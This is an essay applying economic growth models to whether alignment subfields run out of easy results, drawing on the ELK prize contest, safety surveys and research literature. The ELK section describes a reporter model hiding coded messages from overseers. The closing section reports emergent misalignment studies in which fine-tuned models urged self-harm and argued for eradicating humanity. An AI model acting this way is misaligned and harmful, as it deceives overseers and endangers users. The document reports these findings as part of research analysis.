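# Do easy results run out within AI alignment subfields?

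## Alignment subfields and the two effects of past research

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and of how to tell whether they do. An alignment subfield is a line of this research with its own problem, methods and measures of success. Examples include:

- Adversarial robustness, the attempt to make models behave correctly on inputs that someone has designed to make them fail.
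- Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.
- Scalable oversight, the search for ways in which people can supervise AI systems on tasks too long or too difficult for them to check unaided.

As researchers in a subfield accumulate results, the next result may take more effort or less. The common intuition is that it takes more, because people pick the easy results first. An easy result is one that takes little research effort relative to what it contributes, so it can be important and non-obvious. For example, a month's work that changes how everyone in the subfield trains models is easy in this sense, while a three-year project that settles a minor point is not.

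The effort a result takes also depends on when someone attempts it. An experiment that takes a year if the researcher must first write the software may take an afternoon once someone else has published that software. Past research can reduce the supply of easy results by using them up, and increase it by making difficult results easy. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about the same two effects in the wider economy, and their notation can also describe a single subfield.

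### The idea production function

The notation is one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = α S^λ A^φ

A is the knowledge stock, the results a field has accumulated, counted in any chosen unit. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the number of new results per year. S is research effort, measured either as the number of researchers at work or as the number that spending would pay for (at $200,000 each, a budget of $10 million is 50 researchers). The constant α sets the scale and accounts for the choice of units and anything else about the field that does not vary with S or A. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how output changes when more people work at the same time. The exponent φ (phi) determines how output changes as the stock of past results grows, and most of the dispute is about φ.

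The economist Charles Jones has worked with versions of this function since the 1990s. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) writes it with R in place of S. He also gives a second form, which has percentage growth on the left-hand side and replaces φ with β = 1 − φ. The two forms are equivalent, but they can be interpreted differently, as explained below.

The function derives from a growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990. *Growth* (Jones, 1998), a short review of such models, shows that Romer's version amounts to setting φ = 1. Each researcher then adds a fixed percentage to the stock, whatever its size. A constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever, and a larger number makes growth permanently faster. Since the number of researchers grows with the population, the growth rate should keep rising. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*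 (Jones, 1995) argues that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposes a modified model in which φ can take any value below 1, including negative values.

In the modified model, if λ is 1 and research effort grows at a steady rate n, the stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate n/(1 − φ). If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, the stock grows by 8 per cent a year when φ = 0.5 and by 2 per cent when φ = −1. Growth is steady in both cases, so a subfield can produce more results every year as more people join it without those results getting easier to produce.

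In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares research with φ above 0 to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers, because past discoveries make current researchers more productive. Jones compares research with φ below 0 to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. This second case is usually called fishing out.

A hypothetical subfield has 100 results and ten researchers, who each add two results a year. If the stock of results doubles to 200 and the number of researchers stays the same, each researcher's annual output is multiplied by 2^φ. It halves if φ = −1, stays the same if φ = 0, rises by 41% if φ = 0.5, and doubles if φ = 1.

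| φ | Results per researcher-year, after the stock doubles | Yearly growth of the stock (20% before) | Researchers needed to restore 20% growth (if λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 5% | 40 |
| 0 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 10 |

The differences grow over time. After ten years, the same ten researchers would have brought the stock to about 224 results if φ = −1, 300 if φ = 0, 400 if φ = 0.5 and 739 if φ = 1.

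Even with φ = −1, yearly output shrinks without ever reaching zero, so the stock keeps growing. In the equation, easy results "run out" only in the sense that each new result takes more effort than the last. The pond analogy is slightly misleading here, because anglers can catch all 100 fish in a pond.

### Why φ is a net figure

A field can have both effects at once. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) use φ to represent the combined effect of the knowledge that earlier researchers pass on to later ones and the dwindling of technological opportunities. Dwindling opportunities lower φ, and φ becomes negative when they outweigh the knowledge passed on.

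Suppose that in some subfield, each doubling of the stock of past work has two effects on output per researcher. The tools and concepts from that work would, on their own, raise output by 62 per cent (an exponent of 0.7), while the loss of the easiest targets would, on its own, halve it (an exponent of −1). Together they give φ = −0.3, so output per researcher falls by about 19 per cent per doubling. Past work still helps researchers considerably in this example, but an observer who saw only the 19 per cent fall could easily conclude that it helps little.

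A φ of 0 is ambiguous in the same way. It could describe a subfield where no result affects the next, or one where two strong effects cancel. In the second subfield, a funder might raise φ by shifting people towards work that others can reuse, but in the first there is nothing obvious to shift them towards.

The balance between the two effects may also change as a field ages. Early on, the field may gain more from its first tools than it loses in easy targets, but this may not last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in cancer research, where the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. A single exponent fitted to that whole period would describe neither the rise nor the fall.

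### What "harder to find" can mean

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" covers several claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

Strictly, the phrase means that each new result takes more effort than the last, or equivalently that φ is below 0.

A much weaker claim is that each further *percentage* gain takes more research effort. This holds for any φ below 1, even when past work helps a great deal. In the table, the subfield with φ = 0.5 goes from 2 results per researcher-year to 2.83 as it matures, yet its yearly growth drops from 20 to 14 per cent because the stock of results has grown faster than output. Whether the subfield appears to be in decline therefore depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in number of results.

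The best-known evidence in this debate comes from Bloom and colleagues, who define research productivity as percentage growth divided by the effective number of researchers. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Jones converts their measurements into exponents. For the US economy as a whole, φ is about −2 (if λ is 1), but for the density of computer chips, β is about 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8. Chip research therefore shows a strong standing-on-shoulders effect, even though it is also a standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

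Later results may also be less valuable, even if each takes as much effort as before. When A is a plain count, the equation doesn't capture this, because the fiftieth paper on a problem counts as much as the first. One has to look separately at how much effort results take and what effects they have.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, do this for US firms over 45 years, using patents to measure ideas. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, which counts against the strict claim provided that a patent today represents roughly as much as one did decades ago. Firms may instead have started patenting smaller things. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity has held fairly steady, so the data do not show that ideas have lost value. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account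 for has declined.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, likewise doubts the popular story that earlier generations found the easy ideas, and suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Alignment could have a similar problem. A sound, inexpensive method does little for safety if no developer adopts it, and an observer who looked only at deployed systems might mistake slow adoption for a shortage of ideas.

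The unit used to measure progress can determine which of these claims is true. Suppose a subfield defends models against attack, and each new result takes the same effort and halves the share of attacks that succeed. If we measure progress by the number of results, φ = 0, because the effort per result is constant. If we measure it by the percentage points of attack success removed, the gains are 50, then 25, then 12.5, so easy gains seem to be running out. If we measure it by the average number of attempts an attacker needs, progress goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is exponential growth from constant effort, or φ = 1.

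The value of φ also depends on the unit of progress in "quality ladder" growth models. Jones describes each idea in these models as a rung that raises productivity by a constant percentage. If each rung takes the same amount of research, φ is 0 when progress is measured in rungs and 1 when it is measured in productivity. Alignment researchers have no agreed unit of progress, so a claim that a subfield is running out of easy results means little unless its author specifies one.

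### Depletion over time and duplication at one time

Output per researcher can also fall, regardless of past results, because researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and in the equation it makes λ less than 1. Jones and Williams distinguish accidental duplication, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing, from deliberate duplication, as when firms race for a patent. Both can happen in a field where several laboratories work on the same problem.

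With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises total output by 68 per cent, so output per head falls by 16 per cent. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because economists have no consensus on the right figure, and use 0.75 as a robustness check. They also expect duplication to be worse when effort doubles within a single year than when it builds up gradually. If they are right, a subfield that grows suddenly should have more duplication than one that grows slowly.

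Duplication depends on how many people are working now, while depletion depends on what earlier researchers have already found. If half the researchers left tomorrow, duplication would fall at once and those who stayed would each produce more, but depletion would stay the same. Better coordination or publishing failed attempts can reduce duplication, but neither can reverse depletion.

Duplication and depletion are hard to tell apart in practice. Dividing the equation by S gives output per researcher, α S^(λ−1) A^φ. Suppose a subfield doubles both its staff (S) and its stock of results (A), and output per researcher falls by 16 per cent. Duplication alone would produce this fall (λ = 0.75 and φ = 0), and so would depletion alone (λ = 1 and φ = −0.25). More data in which S and A always double together would not separate the two explanations. That requires a period in which S and A do not grow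 in step, such as one in which funding cuts reduce staff while the stock of results remains. Young subfields tend to add people and results together, so such periods may be rare in alignment.

If the most talented people join first, average output will also fall as a subfield expands, even without duplication or depletion. A headcount misses this because it counts all researchers equally. Bloom and colleagues instead measure effort by spending, reasoning that less talented researchers earn less and so count for less.

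### Where the positions part

There are broadly three views on how this applies to alignment. The first is that researchers take the easy results first, so each subfield gradually runs out of them and φ is below 0. The second is that early results make later ones easier by supplying tools, data and clear definitions of the problem, so φ is above 0. The third is that the problems keep changing as AI systems change, so there is no fixed set of results to exhaust, and a φ estimated from a subfield's past is a poor guide to its future.

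The first two positions disagree about whether what early researchers leave behind for others to use outweighs the easy targets they remove. The third disagrees with both about whether a subfield keeps the same problem long enough for that comparison to be meaningful. Holders of any of these views could also disagree about whether old results keep their value when a new kind of model arrives. If old results lose value, A itself can shrink, which the usual equation does not allow for, and researchers may have to find some once-easy results again.

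## The case that early work takes the cheap results first

The view that subfields run out of easy results starts from how researchers choose problems. Someone entering a young subfield can usually tell roughly which open problems would take a month and which would take years. The quick ones are attractive because they lead to a publication sooner and are less likely to yield nothing. If enough people choose them, the problems left for later entrants are harder on average, so those entrants will produce less even if they are just as able and work just as hard.

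### One hundred problems in order of difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a 2014 series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. In his model, an area of research contains many one-off problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. He assumes that difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average worth as much as easy ones, and that no single problem accounts for most of the value.

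His example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of work and each later one takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. If researchers solve them in order of difficulty, the costs are:

| Problems solved | Total work so far | Work on the latest 20 | Work on the latest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 33 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 121 | 88 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 354 | 233 | 18 |
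| 80 | 971 | 618 | 47 |
| 100 | 2,610 | 1,639 | 125 |

Each block of 20 problems brings the same benefit but takes 2.65 times as much effort as the block before it. The first researchers need an average of 1.7 units of effort per problem, and those who arrive after 80 problems have been solved need 82.

This pattern gives logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount of progress. In the example, 200 units of work solve 49 problems, 400 solve 62, 800 solve 76 and 1,600 solve 90, so each doubling adds 13 or 14. The value of an extra unit of work is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, so an extra unit achieves about a fifth as much after total effort has grown fivefold.

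The result doesn't depend on the figure of 1.05. Suppose an area has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000 days. The harder group offers the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work. Cotton-Barratt argues that something similar holds if researchers also know the benefits and start with the problems that offer the most benefit per day of work, because this ratio will also span several orders of magnitude.

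The rule fails at both ends of a field's life. At the start, the easiest problems all take about the same amount of work, so doubling the work from 10 to 20 units nearly doubles the number solved, from 8 to 14. At the end, no problems are left for more work to solve. The exponent φ in the idea production function also varies in this model. Going from 20 solved problems to 40 cuts output per researcher to 38 per cent of its level at 20 (φ of about −1.4), and going from 40 to 80 cuts it to 14 per cent of its level at 40 (φ of about −2.8).

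Researchers don't need to judge difficulty well for this to happen. If they can only sort the 100 problems into an easier half and a harder half, and they start with the easier half and choose at random within each, the first 50 problems take about 4 units of effort each on average, and the last 50 take about 48.

Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who can't judge difficulty at all and so spread their effort equally over every unsolved problem. They still solve the easy problems first, because those need the least work. Progress is slower, since much of the effort goes into problems that nobody will finish for a long time. With 200 units of effort they solve 16 problems instead of 49, and with 1,000 units they solve 58 instead of 80. Returns also decline more slowly. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the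 logarithmic rule. If the area has 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

He is sceptical of this gentler decline because it arises from researchers concentrating on fewer and fewer problems, whereas in most real fields the number of open questions grows as people work on them. His doubt is reasonable, but it also counts against the whole model, which fixes the list of problems in advance.

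If returns are logarithmic and effort grows exponentially, output should grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt cites new drug approvals in the United States, which have been roughly linear over time despite exponentially growing resources, though he says it is unclear how much of this is because the easy discoveries have been used up. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred logarithmic returns in 1978 from his observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially.

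The evidence is weaker for young fields, and most alignment subfields are young. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. If progress follows a square root, quadrupling total effort halves the value of an extra unit of work, while under the logarithmic rule it cuts that value to a quarter. Contributor counts are a rough proxy for progress, as Cotton-Barratt notes, but they suggest that easy results may run out more slowly in a subfield's first years than his main rule implies.

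### Does the ordering assume the conclusion?

One could object that the model proves very little, because sorting problems from easiest to hardest guarantees that the effort per problem rises. If researchers instead picked from the same 100 problems at random, finishing each one before starting another, the expected effort would be 26 units for every problem, and returns would be proportional to effort until the list ran out.

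Nobody can measure the difficulty of a one-off research problem before someone solves it, and in hindsight people tend to describe whatever was solved early as easy. The claim that the easy problems came first then becomes true by definition, and no subfield's history could be evidence against it.

The case of researchers who spread their effort blindly is a partial answer, because easy results still come first even though nobody judges which problems are easy. But this requires problems to vary widely in difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt assumes.

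A better answer comes from a model in which every attempt takes the same effort and nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The economist Samuel Kortum set it out in a working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), and published a later version as *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997). In the model, researchers draw techniques of varying quality at random from a fixed pool, and a technique counts as an advance only if it is better than every earlier one.

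The first idea is always an advance. The second is an advance with probability 1/2, since either of the two is equally likely to be the better. In general, each of the first n ideas is equally likely to be the best of them, so the probability that the latest one is the best is 1/n. The expected number of advances after N ideas is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

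This gives about 2.9 advances after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3 advances, so returns are again logarithmic, this time without any ordering by difficulty.

The same mathematics describes records of any kind, and *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives it in general form. The draws must be independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so that they never tie. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) points out that neither the chance of a record nor the expected number of records depends on the distribution's shape. This argument therefore doesn't assume that research problems spread over several orders of magnitude, which a sceptic might doubt.

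If a subfield tries ten independent ideas every year, it can expect about 2.9 advances in its first year, 0.7 in its second and 0.1 in its tenth. To keep advancing at a steady rate, it has to multiply the total number of ideas it has tried by the same factor each year. AI agents that can try many ideas would raise that total, but each tenfold increase would still add only 2.3 advances.

Kortum built the model to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly flat for decades while the number of industrial researchers rose sharply. More recently, Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research input have been rising in US firms. This casts doubt on that pattern and weakens the reason for thinking that industrial research works as the model describes, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

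The shape of the distribution does determine how much each advance is worth:

- If quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but can be extremely good, each advance is on average the same *percentage* improvement on the last.
- If quality follows an exponential distribution, each advance adds the same *absolute* amount on average.
- If quality has a ceiling and every value below it is equally likely, advances soon become trivial. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best idea averages 0.91 after 10 draws, 0.990 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000.

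Kortum adopts the Pareto case because it lets a constant flow of patents produce steady productivity growth. Even then, productivity gains require a lot of research. He reports that econometric estimates of how strongly productivity responds to the accumulated stock of research are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, ten times as much accumulated research raises productivity by about 26 per cent.

The search model does not assume that good ideas run out. The thousandth idea is as good on average as the first, but it has to beat the best of the previous 999. Whether this applies to a subfield depends on what its researchers count as a result. A new defence against attacks on AI models is useful mainly if it is better than existing defences, so the search model fits this case well. But a newly discovered way for an AI model to fail can be worth knowing about even if it is less serious than those already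 known. A subfield that collects findings like this need not slow down just because its best finding is already very good.

The search model also assumes that the pool of ideas never improves. Kortum says he left out any effect of past discoveries on later ones to keep the model simple, not because he thinks such effects are unimportant. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on his 1997 model, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose quality follows a Pareto distribution in which one idea in four is at least twice as good as the worst in the pool. Once the best known technique is ten times as good as the worst, only one new idea in 100 is an improvement. If researchers instead learn from each advance, so that the worst new idea is always half as good as the best known technique, one new idea in four continues to be an improvement. The search model therefore answers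 the objection about ordering, but it doesn't establish whether later researchers draw from the same pool as earlier ones.

### What alignment researchers have claimed

Alignment researchers often refer to "low-hanging fruit", usually without measuring it. McAleese (2022) writes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that if diminishing returns dominate, alignment research should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from superhuman AI quickly at first, then much more slowly as the easy results run out.

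McAleese lists two other factors that affect the rate. The number of alignment researchers is growing, and their work may become more relevant as the systems they study become more like the ones that will eventually matter. He guesses that the three factors together produce roughly linear progress, with each year of research reducing an initial risk of 50 per cent by about one percentage point. He calls these estimates very uncertain and does not base them on data about any subfield's output. Even linear progress would be compatible with easy results running out quickly, because logarithmic returns produce linear progress when effort grows exponentially.

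In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth claims that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of those that are likely bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He compares them to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines a newcomer who spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Another newcomer works on something easier and gets modest but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like the second newcomer, whether or not the easy work is valuable. Wentworth also suggests that newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem see nowhere to begin, so they turn back to something easier and find a justification afterwards.

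Selection of this kind would put easy problems first even if nobody could judge difficulty in advance, which supports the depletion view. But Wentworth's charge also undermines that view, because Cotton-Barratt's result requires that easy and hard problems be worth about the same on average. If each problem's value in the 100-problem example is proportional to its difficulty, the first 80 problems take 37 per cent of the work and bring 37 per cent of the value, so returns don't diminish. If almost all the value lies in the single hardest problem, the early researchers have produced 99 easy results of little use, and the person who solves the last problem contributes more than all of them combined.

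If Wentworth is right, a subfield could run out of easy results without losing much. He concedes that the easy things may be the right things to work on, and he largely assumes, without arguing, that the field prefers them. His essay is therefore better evidence of one experienced researcher's opinion than of how value and difficulty are related.

Wentworth also thinks that a problem's difficulty depends on who is working on it. In his experience, people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist often see how to approach problems that leave most newcomers stuck. If that is true, the order in which one group solved its problems is weak evidence of what a differently trained group would find easy, and a subfield that seems to its current members to have no easy results left may still have some for others.

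### Neglect as a sign of easy results

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks co-wrote a survey of open problems, part of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, that rates twelve research areas from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. It uses the phrase "low-hanging fruit" for two of them. One is power-averseness, which means getting models to avoid acquiring more power than they need. The other is detecting Trojans, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger.

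The reason given for power-averseness is that almost nobody had worked on it. This reasoning assumes the depletion view, that early work takes the easy results, and infers that an area without early work must still have them. The rating therefore can't also be evidence for that view. The case for Trojan detection is somewhat more direct, since Hendrycks and his co-author describe it as a standard machine-learning problem with emerging benchmarks on which researchers can make repeated improvements.

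The full set of ratings gives the premise little support. If neglected areas had more easy results, they should score higher on tractability. The seven areas with the top score for neglectedness average 1.9 dots out of 3 for tractability, and the three least neglected average 1.7. Automated moral philosophy and cooperative AI, both highly neglected, get the lowest tractability score, and the survey found no one working on automated moral philosophy. With only twelve areas, three possible scores and a single set of judges, the ratings can't rule out a real relationship, but they suggest that a subfield can lack easy results from the beginning.

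Transparency, the attempt to make the inner workings of models understandable, is an example. It also received the lowest tractability score, despite a large community and tens of millions of dollars in funding. Hendrycks and his co-author write that the area had struggled to find a solid line of attack "throughout its existence". On that account, its early researchers never had a supply of easy results to use up.

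### 197 attempts at one problem

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, ran a prize contest in which many people looked for ideas on the same problem. The problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that encouraged people to enter, uses a story to explain the problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers want to learn from it whether a robber has taken the diamond. The robber, or the AI itself, may have tampered with the cameras they use to check. The developers could train an add-on to the model, called a reporter, to answer their questions. The reporter might learn to translate the model's internal information into answers, but it might instead learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe,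 and those answers would look just as good whenever the cameras are accurate.

The Alignment Research Center announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), saying that for each training strategy it had thought of so far, it could describe a case in which that strategy would fail. In an interim announcement, it reported that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The contest drew 197 proposals in total. According to *ELK prize results* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

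The organisers wrote that most proposals explored approaches they had already considered, and that the proposals converged more than they had expected. They could group about 90 per cent of the proposals into a few families, based on the counterexamples they failed on. Of the 29 named entries on their list of prizewinners, 16 belong to a single family.

Proposals in that family would reward the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI perform a task, on the theory that true answers are especially useful. The counterexample is that the reporter can pass hidden information to the second AI, for instance through its choice of words. Many entrants anticipated this and proposed stripping out such signals or requiring consistent answers. The organisers replied that a reporter could still hide a code in details that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the far side of the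 Moon.

Some counterexamples defeated more than one strategy. Several entrants proposed penalising a reporter if its workings were useful for predicting what humans believe. Two others proposed penalising it if someone could easily adapt it to work with many different models. Both strategies fail if the reporter's workings are so scrambled that nobody can use them for anything else.

The proposals overlapped with the organisers' own earlier ideas, as the depletion view predicts, because the organisers had already found the ideas that a capable newcomer reaches within a few weeks. The overlap among the proposals is duplication rather than depletion, because the entrants were working at the same time.

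The convergence also shows that the search model may be too optimistic about a real subfield, since it treats each idea as an independent draw. The expected number of successive advances is about 5.9 with 197 independent ideas, but would be only 3.6 if the proposals contained just 20 distinct ideas. People who have similar training and read the same technical report are likely to think of similar things, so the number of distinct ideas grows more slowly than the number of people.

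The contest has limits as evidence. The organisers grouped proposals by how they failed, which can put quite different ideas into one family. They also acknowledged that they made fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Several proposals contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, so easy ideas had not run out completely.

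The contest also concerned a single problem, and the organisation judging partial solutions had no complete one. Proposals won prizes by surviving the counterexamples listed so far, and the organisers responded to the winning strategies with further difficulties. Cotton-Barratt has a separate model for a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose that solving ELK could take anything from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years, and that the effort required is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. Each doubling of total effort then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. After 10 years of work without a solution, the next researcher-year has about a 2.2 per cent chance of finding one, and after 100 years about 0.4 per cent. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, even though earlier researchers had no easier problems to take.

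## The case that early results make later ones cheaper

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, but it also shows later researchers which approach not to repeat. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches to a problem works, and testing each takes one researcher-year. Researchers who publish their failures will find the working approach after 5.5 researcher-years on average, compared with 10 if they don't publish them and each newcomer picks an approach at random.

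Past research can make later research easier by ruling out dead ends, producing tools and datasets, providing ways to measure progress, and adding methods that others can combine. On the standing-on-shoulders view, these benefits together outweigh the loss of easy targets, so φ is above 0.

### Dead ends, tools and measures

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models how researchers choose questions and how each answer affects later researchers' choices. In an earlier version of the model, each researcher sees what her predecessors discovered but not what they tried. If one researcher fails, the next has the same information, so she asks the same question, looks in the same place and fails too. Research then stops for good. This is an extreme case, because real researchers differ. A footnote adds that publishing failed searches would increase the value of knowledge, and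 that such failures have long been hard to publish.

The organisers of the ELK contest did publish their counterexamples, so a newcomer can skip the approaches that those defeat.

Shared tools and datasets can save even more. Suppose an experiment takes ten months of preparation, mostly writing software and collecting data, and one month to run. Ten teams that each do their own preparation need 110 months in total. If the first team shares its work, they need 20.

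But this drop in effort happens only once. The tenth team's experiment takes a month, just as the second team's did. For φ to stay above 0, the effort per result must keep falling as results accumulate, which requires a steady supply of new tools. After a single good dataset, output per researcher would jump and then level off.

A shared test also makes later progress easier. If two teams each claim to have the better method but test on different models with different questions, a third team can't tell which one to build on. With a common test, it can quickly compare the methods and drop the worse one. But if everyone relies on the same test, a flaw in it affects the whole subfield.

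### Combining methods

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of methods. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds 10 more, one with each existing method. A hundred methods form 4,950 pairs, and another method adds 100.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each successful idea can then be combined with others to produce more.

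Whether such a process runs out can depend on how many methods a subfield starts with. Suppose one pair in 20 yields a useful new method, which researchers can then pair with all the others. If they start with 10 methods, they try the 45 pairs and get two or three new methods. Pairing those with the rest yields about one more, and the rounds continue until, on average, the process ends at 16 methods, when researchers have tried all 120 pairs. If they start with 11 methods, the process never ends.

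The difference arises because a new method creates about as many new pairs as there are existing methods. With fewer than 20 methods, each new one leads to less than one further method on average, and with more than 20 it leads to more than one. Eleven methods provide just enough untried pairs for the subfield to grow past 20. In practice, chance would make this threshold less sharp, and the success rate might fall if researchers tried the most promising pairs first. But the example shows how a small subfield could run out of useful combinations while a slightly larger one kept growing.

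Above the threshold, growth eventually becomes explosive. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer on combinatorial innovation, describes an example in which growth looks roughly exponential for five periods. After that, each period produces so many new ideas that all the earlier ones are negligible by comparison.

Weitzman argues that growth is ultimately limited by how many potential ideas people can process into usable form. If a subfield has 4,950 untested pairs of methods and its members can test 100 a year, they have about 50 years of work. Adding more methods would give them more pairs to test without making anyone more productive, unless researchers can tell in advance which pairs are promising.

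Combinations also change the conclusion of Kortum's search model, in which advances become rarer as researchers draw more ideas. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combines that model with Weitzman's idea and argues that growth does not require Kortum's assumption of a Pareto distribution. If a recipe can include or leave out any of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles that number. In the search model, each doubling of the number of draws adds about 0.7 advances, so every new ingredient brings the same expected number of advances as the last.

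This again assumes that researchers can assess all the recipes. Twenty ingredients already make more than a million.

### What an answer does to the questions around it

Counting pairs ignores how closely research questions are related. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, questions lie along a line, with similar ones close together. Their answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random walk, so the answer to one question is a good guess at the answer to its neighbour and a poorer guess further away. Carnehl and Schneider give the example of proteins, which tend to have similar shapes when their sequences are similar. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in a weekend, a speed they credit to what scientists had learned from other proteins.

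If only one answer is known, the variance of the best guess at distance d from it is d. Between two known answers that are X apart, the variance is d(X − d)/X. At the midpoint this is X/4, half of what it was when only one answer was known. Carnehl and Schneider make the cost of finding an answer, for a given chance of success, proportional to this variance. Answering a second question therefore halves the cost of answering the question midway between it and the first.

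Answering the second question also changes the value of answering that middle question. An answer is valuable because it improves decisions about that question and its neighbours, but people act on a guess only if its variance is below some tolerance. If that tolerance is 1, the paper's formulas give these values for the middle question before and after someone answers the second one.

| Distance between first and second question | Cost of middle question, before → after | Benefit, before → after | Benefit per unit of cost, before → after |
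|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.46 → 0.08 | 0.92 → 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.83 → 0.33 | 0.83 → 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 → 1 | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 1.33 |
| 6 | 3 → 1.5 | 1.50 → 1.85 | 0.50 → 1.23 |

When the two known answers are close together, people can already guess what lies between them, so the middle question loses more in value than it saves in effort. When they are more than about 2.4 apart, the middle question becomes a better use of effort than before. At a distance of 6, it also becomes more valuable in absolute terms, because answering it splits one wide gap, where guesses near the middle are unreliable, into two narrower gaps where guesses are good throughout.

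A discovery can therefore use up easy results or create them, depending on how far it is from what people already know. A subfield whose early results are close together will tend to have a low φ, while one whose early results are far apart leaves useful gaps for later researchers to fill.

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers left to themselves choose questions that are too narrow, and they fail too often. A patient funder can do better by directing one researcher to a question far from existing knowledge, called a moonshot, provided that research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. The answer is worth less at first than a nearer one would be, but later researchers do more valuable work filling the gap between it and what was already known. Carnehl and Schneider compare the moonshot to an investment in infrastructure.

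Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, disputes how general this argument is. In his model, which has two periods and costless research, an ideal planner never pushes the frontier outwards and then returns to fill in the region behind it. He concludes that moonshots are a second-best policy. Carnehl and Schneider also say they have a single mature discipline in mind, a description that fits few alignment subfields.

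### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment began with an unexpected finding that many other researchers soon took up. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, meaning they trained the finished model further on this narrow task. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for eradicating humanity. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

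The size of the effect depended on which questions were used. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6 per cent.

Edward Turner and colleagues made the effect much easier to study in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). A model organism here is a simple, well-understood case that researchers use for experiments, as biologists use fruit flies. Others had trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time, and only 67 per cent of its answers were coherent. Turner and colleagues instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme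 sports. Coherence rose to 99 per cent and misalignment to as much as 40 per cent. They also produced the effect, at lower rates, in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

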